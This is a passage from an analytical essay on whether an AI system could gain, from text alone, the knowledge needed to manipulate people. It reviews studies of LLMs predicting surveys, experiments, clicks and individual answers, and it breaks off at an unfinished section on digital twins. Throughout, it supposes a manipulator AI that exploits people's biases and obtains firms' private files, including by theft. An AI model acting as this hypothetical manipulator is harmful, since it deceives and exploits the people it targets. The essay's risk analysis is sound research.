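Most social media users post very little. The polling organisation Pew Research Center (2019) found that the most active 10 percent of American Twitter users wrote 80 percent of the tweets. Pew later found that the most active quarter produced 97 percent in the summer of 2021. On TikTok, the most active quarter of American adult users made 98 percent of the group's public videos, and about half had never posted one (Pew Research Center, 2024). In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom found that 49 percent of adult social media users post, share or comment, down from 61 percent in 2024.

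Suppose that 10 percent of a town's residents post about a plan to close the high street to cars, and that 70 percent of them support it. Among the other 90 percent, who don't post, only 40 percent do. An estimate based on the posts would put the town's support at 70 percent, but the true figure is 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 40, or 43 percent. The error equals the silent share of residents times the difference in support between the two groups, which is 0.9 × 30, or 27 percentage points. Collecting more posts from the same residents would not reduce this error. A survey of 1,000 residents chosen at random would usually come within about three points of the true figure.

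The example assumes that people who post hold very different views from people who don't. Pew's 2019 study found that frequent tweeters were more likely than people who rarely tweeted to be women and to tweet regularly about politics, but that the two groups' attitudes differed only modestly on many subjects. If 65 percent of the silent residents supported the plan, the posts would be off by only 4.5 points. Unequal participation therefore shows that posts could mislead, but finding out whether they do requires measuring the silent group's views on each question.

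An AI can learn about people who don't post online without talking to anyone. Surveys can reach these people, and the published results are part of the text that models read. Platforms can also log which videos they watch to the end and which they skip.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe mathematically how the mix of writers affects a model. They treat a language model fresh from pretraining as a mixture of the people who wrote its text. If *u* is the next thing someone says, *c* is the conversation so far and *z* is the speaker's state of mind, including beliefs, emotions and goals, then

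p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

Using what it learned from its training text, the model in effect predicts what sort of person is speaking, then what such a person would say. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the result will match what people say only if that text is representative. In the town, nearly all the speakers the model learns from would be residents who post.

However, the mixture changes with the conversation. Kang and colleagues found that even a short sample of someone's dialogue makes a pretrained model continue more like that person. The wrong proportions are therefore most harmful to predictions about groups. A model that overestimates support for the plan across the town may still do well with an elderly shopkeeper who has just explained his worries about deliveries, as long as people like him appear somewhere in its training text.

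### Languages and cultures

The coverage of languages is even more uneven. *Holes in the web*, an essay in Aeon, reports that English accounts for 44 percent of the content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, though only about 20 percent of the world's people speak it. About 7.5 percent speak Hindi, which accounts for 0.2 percent of the content. English therefore has roughly 80 times as much text per speaker as Hindi. But the archive has more than 300 billion pages, so 0.2 percent is about 600 million pages, which may still be enough to learn from.

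Two early studies found that models' opinions were skewed too. Atari, Xue and colleagues (*Which Humans?*, 2023) put questions from the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT 1,000 times each and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The more a nation differed culturally from the United States, the less its answers tended to resemble GPT's (a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations with a measure of cultural distance). The researchers also asked GPT to list ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am...". It mostly gave personal characteristics, as Westerners tend to, whereas people in many other societies more often mention family ties and social roles.

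*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) used opinion polls on subjects from abortion to automation to compare models with 60 demographic groups in the United States. The models' opinions differed from the groups' by about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change, and the mismatch persisted when the researchers steered the models towards a particular group. The groups whose opinions the models reflected poorly included people over 65 and widowed people. Missing text may not be the only cause. Some models tuned with human feedback leaned to the left, which suggests that post-training contributed.

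Most of Atari and colleagues' tests asked for GPT's own answers, but a manipulator needs to predict how other people would answer. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) also asked for a model's own judgements, but in the languages of each country. GPT-4o-mini's answers varied with the language, yet they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Its judgements of bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging were also harsher than the public's in most countries. A system that used those answers to predict public opinion would underestimate how many people excuse such behaviour.

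*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of prompting a model to answer as people in a given country would. Four models answered 101 questions from the World Values Survey, and the paper measured how far each answer was from the distribution of people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's own answers in English were about 0.34 away from those of the countries tested. Asking in the local language didn't help. The distance fell to 0.31 when GPT-5.4 played a person from the country, and to 0.27 when it forecast what such a person would say. It could not have reached zero on most questions, because the model gave a single answer while people's answers varied. Forecasting also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better with it than with role play. All four models had trouble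 with questions about democracy and trust in institutions.

So models can contain information about other cultures that their own answers don't show. But even when researchers tell models whom to imitate, they imitate people from some countries more accurately than others. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) told nine open models to answer as people from a given country with two other traits, such as age and education, and compared the answers with survey results from 59 countries. The models did better on richer and more technologically advanced countries. The differences were consistent but not huge, with a standard deviation between countries of only 3 to 5 percent of a model's average accuracy. These models were also older than the ones Wedgwood and colleagues used.

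Newer models do well on Europe, which is unusually well documented. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 differences of opinion between a group and its country as a whole. The models got the direction right 79 to 83 percent of the time, counting "no difference" as half right. Individuals outside the best-documented countries seem to be harder to predict. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), the best model tied with a simple lookup based on demographic traits when predicting individual answers to the US General Social Survey. On the World Values Survey, every model scored 14 to 22 percentage points below the lookup.

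Jian and colleagues tried two remedies that bear on the second premise, both using existing records. Further training on text in a particular language improved accuracy for speakers of that language, though unevenly. Giving the model the same group's answers to three related questions improved both accuracy and equality between countries more often than the further training did.

Some knowledge is missing from online text because it was never written down. Aeon's essay describes the Neeruganti, a community that managed the lakes around Bengaluru in India for centuries. Its elders still advise on restoring the lakes, but they pass on their knowledge by word of mouth, in their own language. Someone has to talk to them to learn it, though an anthropologist could do that and an AI could later read the notes.

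### What people say about themselves

People's writing about themselves is partly a performance. The sociologist Erving Goffman argued in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959) that people manage the impression they make on others much as actors do. On social media, they also have time to prepare what they present. In *Everybody Lies* (2017), the economist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz compared how people completed the phrase "my husband is" on social media and in Google searches. The most common completions on social media included "the best" and "my best friend". "Amazing" was common in both places, but the top searches also included "a jerk" and "mean".

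This example also suggests a remedy, which is to use what people write privately or anonymously. People type things into search engines that they would hide from their friends, and sometimes from a pollster. Stephens-Davidowitz used the frequency of searches containing a racist slur to estimate how many votes Barack Obama lost because of racial prejudice, and his estimate was larger than surveys had implied. Detailed search histories are private, so most of this evidence is missing from a model's training text. But anonymous forums are public, and people use them to confess to affairs, debts and grudges. Anonymous writers may exaggerate or invent things, but they have less reason to flatter themselves than they would in front of people they know.

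Honest people can also be wrong about their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right more than three times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied it. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who had only read about an experiment often guessed the same reasons that its participants gave. They concluded that participants often drew on common beliefs about why people do things rather than observing their own thoughts.

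A system that learned from shoppers' explanations could therefore predict what they would say about the stockings without knowing how to sell them. Sales records and the table's layout would show the effect of position without anyone having to ask the shoppers. Text can also help, because psychologists have published thousands of experiments, including this one, on influences that people don't notice in themselves.

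People also fail to do what they sincerely intend to do. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing participants' intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations compared with a control group, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. A manipulator that judged messages by what people promised to do would overestimate the messages' effect on behaviour. It could roughly halve its estimates to correct for this on average, but it still wouldn't know which people would keep their promises.

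Kang and colleagues discuss the same problem for simulated people. Training text contains no direct record of what its authors did, though people often write about what they have done and what they want to do. Because plans are a poor guide to action, they advise setting the simulation at a later time and asking the simulated person what he has just done. The idea is plausible, but their experiments measured how well models continue conversations, not whether they predict actions. Reports of past behaviour can also be wrong. In election surveys, for instance, more people usually say they voted than actually did.

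Recorded reactions can narrow part of this gap. In *PHORECAST* (Qadri, Nhu and colleagues, 2025), more than 1,000 Americans looked at public health posters and rated their emotions, their concern and their motivation to change, mostly on nine-point scales. Before training on these responses, one of Meta's Llama models predicted the exact rating 17 percent of the time, no better than random guessing. After training, it did so about 40 percent of the time. Google's Gemma also got better at predicting exact ratings, but it was already within two points 78 percent of the time, and training barely changed that. The ratings record how people said they felt about a poster on smoking, but the researchers would need health or purchase records to find out who stopped smoking.

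### What people seldom write down

*The Tacit Dimension* (1966), by the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is the classic account of tacit knowledge. Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell" and gave the example of recognising one face among thousands without being able to say how. A skilled nurse may likewise sense that a patient is hiding something without being able to explain what gave it away.

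But tacit knowledge can still leave plenty of evidence in text, as the models' fluent Chinese shows. So can other skills that people use in writing, such as calming an angry customer by email. Text is a much poorer guide to skills that people use in person. Video of many doormen, both successful and unsuccessful, would teach a system more than text about how to get a drunk to leave quietly. Such knowledge can be recorded even when people cannot put it into words. Polanyi himself noted that witnesses who could not describe a face could help the police reconstruct it by choosing from pictures of noses and mouths.

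Tone and timing also disappear when speech becomes text. In *Egocentrism Over E-mail* (2005), Justin Kruger and colleagues asked people to send one another sarcastic and serious statements by voice or email. Listeners could tell which was which about three times in four, while readers of emails did little better than chance. In *Universals and Cultural Variation in Turn-Taking in Conversation* (2009), Tanya Stivers and colleagues found that speakers of ten languages typically answer a yes-or-no question within about a fifth of a second, and that answers that disappoint the questioner's expectation tend to come later. An ordinary transcript omits pauses that can warn of a refusal. Podcasts, films and recordings of customer calls preserve them, and video adds gestures. Sensations inside the body are harder to record, although models have learned a good deal about them from people's descriptions.

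Long relationships leave an even thinner record. Kang and colleagues point out that most dialogue in training text is short or consists of messages sent at different times. Diaries are an exception, because some people keep them online for months or years, and the researchers are using simulated diary entries to explore how people change. Novels and published letters also cover long periods, but nobody writes down most of what a married couple say to each other. The couple's phones may hold ten years of messages, and a system that could get them would learn more about how the two make up after a quarrel than it could from any novel.

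Online text also leaves out, less obviously, much of what people don't know, because they rarely write about facts they have never heard of. A fraudster profits from knowing what a victim doesn't know. Kang and colleagues report that models have difficulty imitating less educated people because they cannot easily set aside what they learned in training. Pretrained models do reproduce many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people make them.

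Lastly, outsiders cannot read a great deal of text, such as office email, medical notes and bank records. Lee was referring to this scattered knowledge when he mentioned private databases. Some of it does become public. After the energy company Enron collapsed, an American regulator published about half a million emails from some 150 Enron employees, which show how they flattered their bosses and arranged their lunches. An AI can learn from them how offices work in general, but to learn who approves payments at one particular firm, it needs that firm's files, whether it buys them, steals them or gets them from an employer who has connected it to the office email.

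### Which gaps a manipulator would notice

People who think text is enough can agree that it leaves out all of these things and reply that a gap matters only if the manipulator needs the missing information and can't infer it from what people have recorded. For example, a criminal who sends out a million false messages about undelivered parcels doesn't need the Neeruganti's knowledge of lakes or anyone's tone of voice.

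| What the text lacks | What could supply it | When a manipulator would need it |
|---|---|---|
| The views of people who don't post | Surveys, or platforms' records of silent users | The plan depends on public opinion |
| Thinly documented languages and cultures | More text in those languages, or interviews where nothing is written | The targets belong to one of them |
| What people do, and why | Records of purchases, attendance or movement, and published experiments | Success depends on an action, not an answer |
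| Tone, gesture and timing | Audio and video | The approach is by telephone or in person |
| Private files | Access to the files | The manipulator must pass as a colleague |
| One person's response to an untried approach | Live contact with that person | Nobody else can take the target's place |

Only the last row strictly requires interaction, because no record can contain a reply to a question nobody has asked. Even then, the manipulator may be able to guess the reply from how similar people answered similar questions. For example, Mrs Jones of Mill Road may avoid vaccination for a reason only her sister knows, but if most people who avoid it have one of five reasons, a letter can address all five.

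The sceptic can fairly reply that a system may not know what its text lacks. If it took the town's posts at face value, it would act confidently on a figure of 70 percent support and discover the mistake only when the campaign failed. A system that had read Pew's reports would know not to trust the posts. But if it knew only that a tenth of residents post and that 70 percent of those support the plan, true support could be anywhere between 7 and 97 percent. To narrow that range, it would need evidence about the residents who don't post, or about people like them elsewhere.

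## Predicting how groups of people respond

Researchers can test directly how much these gaps matter by asking a language model to predict how people will answer a survey or react in an experiment, then comparing its predictions with what people said or did. If the second premise is right and most of the knowledge a manipulator needs is unwritten, a model that learned mainly from text should predict people badly.

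### How researchers run the tests

Suppose the health service sends letter A to 1,000 randomly chosen residents and letter B to another 1,000, then asks them all how likely they are to get a flu vaccination, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the average answer is 58 after letter A and 54 after letter B, the effect of sending A instead of B is 4 points.

To simulate this experiment, a researcher writes a prompt that describes one resident, such as a retired woman of 62 who left school at 16. The prompt also includes one of the letters, the question and the permitted answers. Most studies have used simple prompts of this kind, according to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025). The researcher repeats the request for hundreds of invented residents, averages the model's answers for each letter and subtracts one average from the other. A shorter method is to describe the experiment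 to the model and ask it to forecast the difference.

One accurate prediction could be luck, so researchers repeat this for many experiments and calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real effects. Because experiments use different scales, they often express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If the residents' answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 4 points is 0.2 standard deviations.

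A model's training data may include an experiment's results, in which case the model is recalling the outcome rather than predicting it. Recalling old results would be little help to a manipulator with an untested message. Researchers therefore test models on experiments that are unpublished or whose results came out after the model's training data ends.

### Forecasting the effects of experiments

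The best-known test is by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects, and had GPT-4 predict how the participants would respond. The correlation between the predicted and real effects was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* reports that it was similarly high for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data. But the correlation was low for field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life, and for differences between demographic groups, such as whether a message works better on women than on men.

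So GPT-4 was good at predicting which messages move the average American in a survey, but much worse at predicting which Americans a message moves. Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. According to *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

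GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, could barely predict how groups of people respond. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked both models to forecast the results of one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the real effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts. This is only one study, but because both models learned mostly from text, it suggests that GPT-3.5 made poor use of what it had read, not that text lacked the information.

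The evidence on field experiments is harder to interpret. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78 percent accuracy in predicting the results of 276 experiments. Accuracy was lower for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. But the experiments came from well-known economics papers, which may have been in the model's training data.

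Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, took much more care over this problem. She gave models the plans that economists had registered before their studies and asked for forecasts of 1,459 effects reported in 36 papers. All the results first appeared after the models' training data reportedly ended. The models had no access to the web, and she asked them to say if they remembered a result. They never reported remembering one from these papers, though they did for some papers she had excluded because their findings were already public. She also removed the papers each model had forecast best, in case a few results had leaked, and the models still did better than a simple benchmark on the rest.

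The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could be tested fairly on only 862 of the effects, from 21 papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported result. Most of the effects were small, so simply predicting the average effect from the other papers also came close, with a median error of 0.082. The table compares average squared errors, which give large misses extra weight, on the same 862 effects.

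| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Astra's error was therefore just over half that of always guessing zero. The models also estimated their uncertainty fairly well. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80 percent of the time, and five of the six models gave ranges that contained it 75 to 83 percent of the time. Some of her questions were about behaviour, such as whether a visitor to a shop would buy something. But she chose studies with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to forecast, and the models read an economist's description of the whole study, which would usually explain what the intervention was meant to achieve.

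### Right order, wrong size

Predicted effects can correlate highly with the actual effects and still be the wrong size. Suppose that four letters raise vaccination rates by 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points, and that a model predicts 3, 6, 9 and 12. The correlation is 1, because multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves a correlation unchanged. Yet the predictions are wrong by 5 points on average, while predicting that none of the letters would work would be wrong by only 2.5.

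GPT-4's predictions had much the same fault. GPT-4 was good at predicting which treatments worked better than others, but poor at predicting how well any of them worked. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed 156 comparisons from the experiments that Hewitt and colleagues had collected. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.81, but GPT-4's average squared error was only 10 percent lower than if it had predicted zero every time. When they rescaled the predictions by a factor estimated from the other experiments, the improvement rose to 66 percent. This correction needs results from real experiments, but plenty are available in published papers.

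How much this exaggeration matters depends on what the manipulator has to decide. The advertiser described earlier broke even if its advertisement raised sales by 0.25 percentage points. If a model predicts a rise of 0.6 points and the true figure is 0.2, an advertiser that relies on the prediction loses money. But if it has already decided to advertise and only wants the best of ten advertisements, it can ignore the exaggeration. Some researchers have proposed using models to rank interventions in this way. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that such a ranking is coarser than it seems, and that only comparison with human data can show how much coarser.

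Models can also underestimate how much people respond. Shao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play the participants in two experiments that told people how many others shared their concern about climate change. On one index of what participants believed about other people's views, the real participants moved by 0.351 standard deviations and the simulated ones by 0.065, so a correction that shrinks exaggerated predictions would make this one less accurate.

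A model can also give realistic answers but misjudge effects. If its answers are 10 points too high for every resident after both letters, it still gets the difference between the letters right. If they are 5 points too high after letter A and 5 too low after letter B, each answer is closer to the truth but the difference is wrong by 10. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) found this problem in an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries, which tested 11 ways of changing attitudes and behaviour on climate. Three small models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions fitted to real responses, but they misjudged the effects by 8.7 to 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, about twice as much as the regressions did. Showing the models examples of similar people's answers made their individual answers more accurate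 but worsened their estimates of the effects in eight of nine comparisons.

The models made their largest errors when predicting what people did. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was only 0.11 among the real participants but 0.39 in the simulations, so the models exaggerated how far people act on their beliefs. When Li and Ji rewrote some of the messages to argue the opposite, the models' predictions about belief generally moved in the right direction, but their predictions about action did not move consistently. Li and Ji tested only cheap models from 2024 and 2025, and larger ones may do better.

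How a model is asked may matter as much as which model is used. *Bias Cascade* (2026) tested models on 30 classic social science experiments and found that judgements of an effect's direction were right more often than simulations of the participants. In Wedgwood and colleagues' survey tests, most models also did better at forecasting than at role play. Vivalt asked models for forecasts too, and the predicted effects were nearly the right size. When a recent model predicted an effect one unit larger, the real effect was larger by 0.86 to 0.90 units on average. A manipulator would choose whichever method works better.

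### Simulated people are too much alike

A model can predict the average answer to a survey question and still be wrong about how much people's answers vary. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT to play a range of Americans and say how warmly they felt towards 11 social and political groups. Its average answers were close to those in a large national election survey, but varied less than real people's. Its answers also often showed the wrong relationships between people's characteristics and their feelings. Small changes to the prompt altered the results, as did repeating the same prompt three months later.

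For some schemes, the manipulator needs to know about the variety that the simulation leaves out. If one stranger in ten would call the police, a simulation in which a thousand strangers all politely decline may get the average response about right but miss the hundred who would call.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models predict the whole distribution of a group's answers. It combines 20 sets of human data, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality tests, with participants from more than 130 countries. A model scores 100 if its predicted distribution matches the real one and 0 if it does no better than treating all the answers as equally likely. For example, if 90 percent of people say yes to a question and 10 percent say no, a model that predicts 66 and 34 percent scores about 40, because its prediction is 40 percent of the way from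 an even split to the real distribution.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8, the highest of 45 models. Most scored under 20, and ten scored below zero. Models did best on surveys of opinions and worse on choices, such as which gamble to take. Even the best models were often less accurate than a guess that answers would split evenly when the questions were about conspiracy theories or about how willing people are to use others for their own ends. These results are relevant to manipulation because a fraudster profits from odd beliefs and has to watch out for other schemers. The models were also less accurate when Hu and colleagues asked about particular groups, especially groups defined by how religious they were.

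These models are old, and newer ones probably do better, because larger models scored higher within each family and, across eight models, the score had a correlation of 0.94 with performance on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. But letting a model reason for longer before answering hardly helped, so the improvement may have to come from something other than longer reasoning.

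### Changing one letter

Predictions can also go wrong when a new situation looks like a familiar one. An earlier study found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios and people's. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the models had seen many similar sentences in training. They changed a word or two, sometimes a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios to alter the meaning substantially. The table shows average ratings before and after the change, where negative numbers mean immoral.

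| Scenario and change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him, changed to "shave" him | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Closing a lift before an elderly "neighbor" could get in, changed to "mosquito" | −2.36 to 1.22 | −3.47 to −3.28 |
| Paying off debts before buying "things for themselves", changed to "food for their children" | 2.56 to −0.32 | 3.70 to 3.81 |
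| "Broke" a wounded combatant's hand to gain information, changed to "took" | −2.30 to −1.16 | −3.94 to −2.59 |

In the first three cases, GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same rating as before. In the last, it changed its rating about as much as people did, so it did not always miss single-word changes. Its ratings of the original beard scenario also varied far less than people's, with a standard deviation of 0.04 compared with 1.8.

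Schröder and colleagues argue that language models generalise to text with similar wording, and that nobody should expect them to generalise to situations with a similar meaning. They conclude that researchers must check a model against real people in every new use. The evidence for this general claim is fairly thin, since GPT-4o-mini is a small model and some of the test scenarios, such as one about elderly mosquitoes, are unlike real messages. But the weakness would seriously limit a manipulator. A request to an accounts clerk may look like an ordinary one except for a single word that makes her suspicious, and a model with this weakness would predict that she will approve it.

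### Expecting people to be sensible

Suppose people can choose between a certain $40 and a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. The coin toss is worth $50 on average, so someone who cared only about the average would take it, but many people prefer the certain $40. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu et al., 2024) compared models' predictions with a large set of human choices between gambles. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, predicted choices that followed the average payoffs much more closely than people's real choices did.

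Liu and colleagues also found that the models and human participants drew similar conclusions from other people's choices, because people, like the models, tend to assume that others are rational. A model may therefore have learned from text how people think others behave. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had a similar problem when they explained their choice of stockings.

Someone who assumes people are more sensible than they are will miss chances to exploit their mistakes, but models can drop this assumption when told how. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models judge defendants' guilt from the evidence in old London criminal trials. By default, the models revised their opinions roughly in line with probability theory. When the prompt contained an equation for a particular bias, such as clinging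 to one's first opinion, large models could follow it fairly well, though small ones struggled. Psychologists have published many such equations, but to use them, a manipulator would still need to know which bias its audience has.

### Predicting where people click

*What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared GPT-4.1's clicks with those of 3,431 people across 45 tasks. The people had taken part in 12 studies in which organisations showed them a picture of a website, app or diagram and asked where they would click first to complete a task, such as activating a membership. GPT-4.1 received the same pictures and instructions, and its pattern of clicks differed significantly from people's in 53 percent of the tasks. The newer GPT-5.2 did not fix the problem, and neither did step-by-step reasoning or detailed descriptions of the participants.

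The researchers work with UXtweak, a company that runs such studies on real people and so has an interest in the outcome. The test also depends on reading a picture of a screen, which some models do badly. A model that clicks in the wrong place may correctly predict what people want but be wrong about where the button is or what catches the eye. Even so, the result suggests that a model that does well on surveys won't necessarily do well at predicting an action as simple as a click.

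### Missing data or later training?

These failures have at least two possible causes. The knowledge may be missing from the text, as the second premise suggests, or the model may have learned it in pretraining and post-training may have damaged it. A model trained to give the best answer is likely to be bad at imitating people, who often give worse answers.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after post-training. They assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. For each response, they measured the probability a model gave to what the participant did next, much as in pretraining. The post-trained models did worse in almost every comparison. The average decline was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14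 for models trained to reason step by step.

Instruction training has worsened predictions of people more in newer models. In Alibaba's Qwen family, it made them worse by 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 and by 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the pretrained models kept improving. The decline was largest on tasks about language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that pretrained models pick up human biases and shortcuts from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This explanation fits well with Liu and colleagues' finding that models expect people to be more rational than they are.

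SimBench reports better results from post-training. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after instruction training and found that it improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and the training made predictions worse on the questions that divided people most. Overall, larger models predicted better after the training. Instruction training seems to help a model understand the question but also make it favour a single answer.

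The two studies also gave models different tasks. Binz and colleagues tested how well models continue a participant's record, while Hu and colleagues let the post-trained models state percentages for the whole group. Post-training may therefore make a model worse at imitating people but better at forecasting their responses. That would explain how GPT-4 and Astra, both post-trained, could forecast experiments so well.

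Post-training thus causes some of the failures, but probably not most of them. Its average effect on human-likeness was small, and the best model in SimBench without it scored only 15.9, though that model was much smaller than the leading ones. Researchers can test more directly whether models lack data by giving them some.

### What records of behaviour add

In 2025, Marcel Binz and other researchers described a model called Centaur in *Nature*. They built it by further training Llama 3.1, a text-trained model with 70 billion parameters, on about 10 million responses from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of participants who were not in its training data more accurately than most of the specialised models psychologists had built for particular experiments.

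According to Schröder and colleagues, Bowers and colleagues objected that nobody had given Centaur hard tests, that it can behave implausibly because it lacks the limits of a human mind, and that it is unclear how to get a theory of psychology out of it. A system without human limits might, for instance, repeat a list of digits too long for anyone to remember. Schröder and colleagues included Centaur in their own test and found that it also departed from people's judgements when the wording changed.

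Binz and colleagues' later study partly answers the complaint about easy tests. On new tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people better than the original model did, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. That gain is about twice the loss in accuracy that post-training usually causes. But the new tasks were still psychology experiments. On SimBench's broader mixture, Centaur scored only 8.5, while ordinary instruction training brought the same original model to 16.6. The objection about theory, though very important to psychologists, hardly matters to a manipulator, who can use a prediction without understanding why it is right.

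Kolluri, Wu and colleagues have since trained models on a wider range of experiments. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) used 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. The training made their best model's predictions 36 percent better aligned with real responses in studies that were entirely new to it.

Most of these records contain answers and choices that researchers asked people for. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, instead used records of what readers did unprompted. Between 2013 and 2015, the news site Upworthy tested different headlines for the same article by showing them to readers at random and counting the clicks. Jung and An selected pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates, trained a small model on the earlier ones and tested it on 2,892 later ones.

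Before this training, the small model picked the more popular headline 53.7 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards it was right 86.5 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a far more powerful model without the training, was right 72.1 percent of the time, slightly less often than a simple statistical program that had learned from the same clicks. The small model had initially favored headlines that asked a question, although questions reduced clicks. In one pair, Opus and the untrained small model both picked a headline that asked why nobody calls Batman crazy over one that agreed he has a mental illness. The first got 0.27 percent of readers to click, and the second got 1.2 percent.

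Opus had learned something useful about readers from text alone, but the clicks contained a lot of information that it either had not learned or did not use. This supports the sceptic's view that reading what people write is a poor substitute for evidence of what they do. It does not support the third premise, that a system must observe or deal with people itself to get such evidence, because the clicks are a passive record that Upworthy's readers made years before the model existed.

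The benefit of training on records of behaviour varied with the behaviour being predicted. It improved predictions of which short videos people would like by 20 percentage points. For clicks on news stories, the trained model only matched a model without that training that could see each reader's history. No method that used text alone did much better than chance at predicting how long people would watch a video, perhaps because that depends on pictures and sound that a description leaves out. Jung and An's headline model also learned from one website's audience, and they did not test whether it could choose headlines for another audience. A manipulator targeting another audience would want data on that audience's clicks, which usually belongs to the company that runs the site.

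## Predicting what a particular person will do

A health service can correctly forecast that 400 of a town's 1,000 residents will come for a flu vaccination without knowing whether a particular resident will. Without more information, its best guess for each resident is that they won't come, which is right 60 percent of the time but wrong for everyone who does.

Personal data can improve the guess a great deal. Suppose 400 residents also came last year. This year 320 of them return, and 80 of the other 600 join them. If the service guesses that everyone will do what they did last year, it is right about the 320 who return and the 520 who stay away again. Its accuracy rises from 60 to 84 percent of residents, although the forecast for the town hasn't changed. The service needed only a clinic's list, which is a passive record, and didn't have to watch or question anybody.

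Researchers have tried to go further with digital twins. A digital twin is a language model that uses data about one real person, such as an interview or survey answers, to predict how that person would answer new questions.

### The noise ceiling

Nobody can predict people's survey answers perfectly, because people sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. Researchers therefore ask participants the same questions twice, usually a couple of weeks apart, and treat the agreement between the two sets of answers as a noise ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach.

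Suppose that people repeat their own answers 80 percent of the time and that their digital twins match 68 percent of the answers. Dividing 68 by 80 gives an adjusted score of 85 percent, but much of that score may not depend on personal data. If always guessing the most common answer to each question matches 60 percent, a program with no data about the person gets an adjusted score of 75 percent. The personal data has added only 8 points to the raw score, out of a possible 20 between the 60 percent baseline and the 80 percent ceiling.

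The true ceiling can also be higher than people's agreement with themselves. If a woman says yes to a question with a probability of 0.887 each time she hears it, her answers on two occasions will both be yes or both be no with a probability of 0.887² + 0.113², or about 0.80. But a predictor who always says yes will be right 88.7 percent of the time. If every question were like this one, the twin's adjusted score would be 68 divided by 88.7, or 77 percent. An adjusted score is therefore hard to interpret without the raw score and the score of a simple guess.

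### Twins built from two-hour interviews

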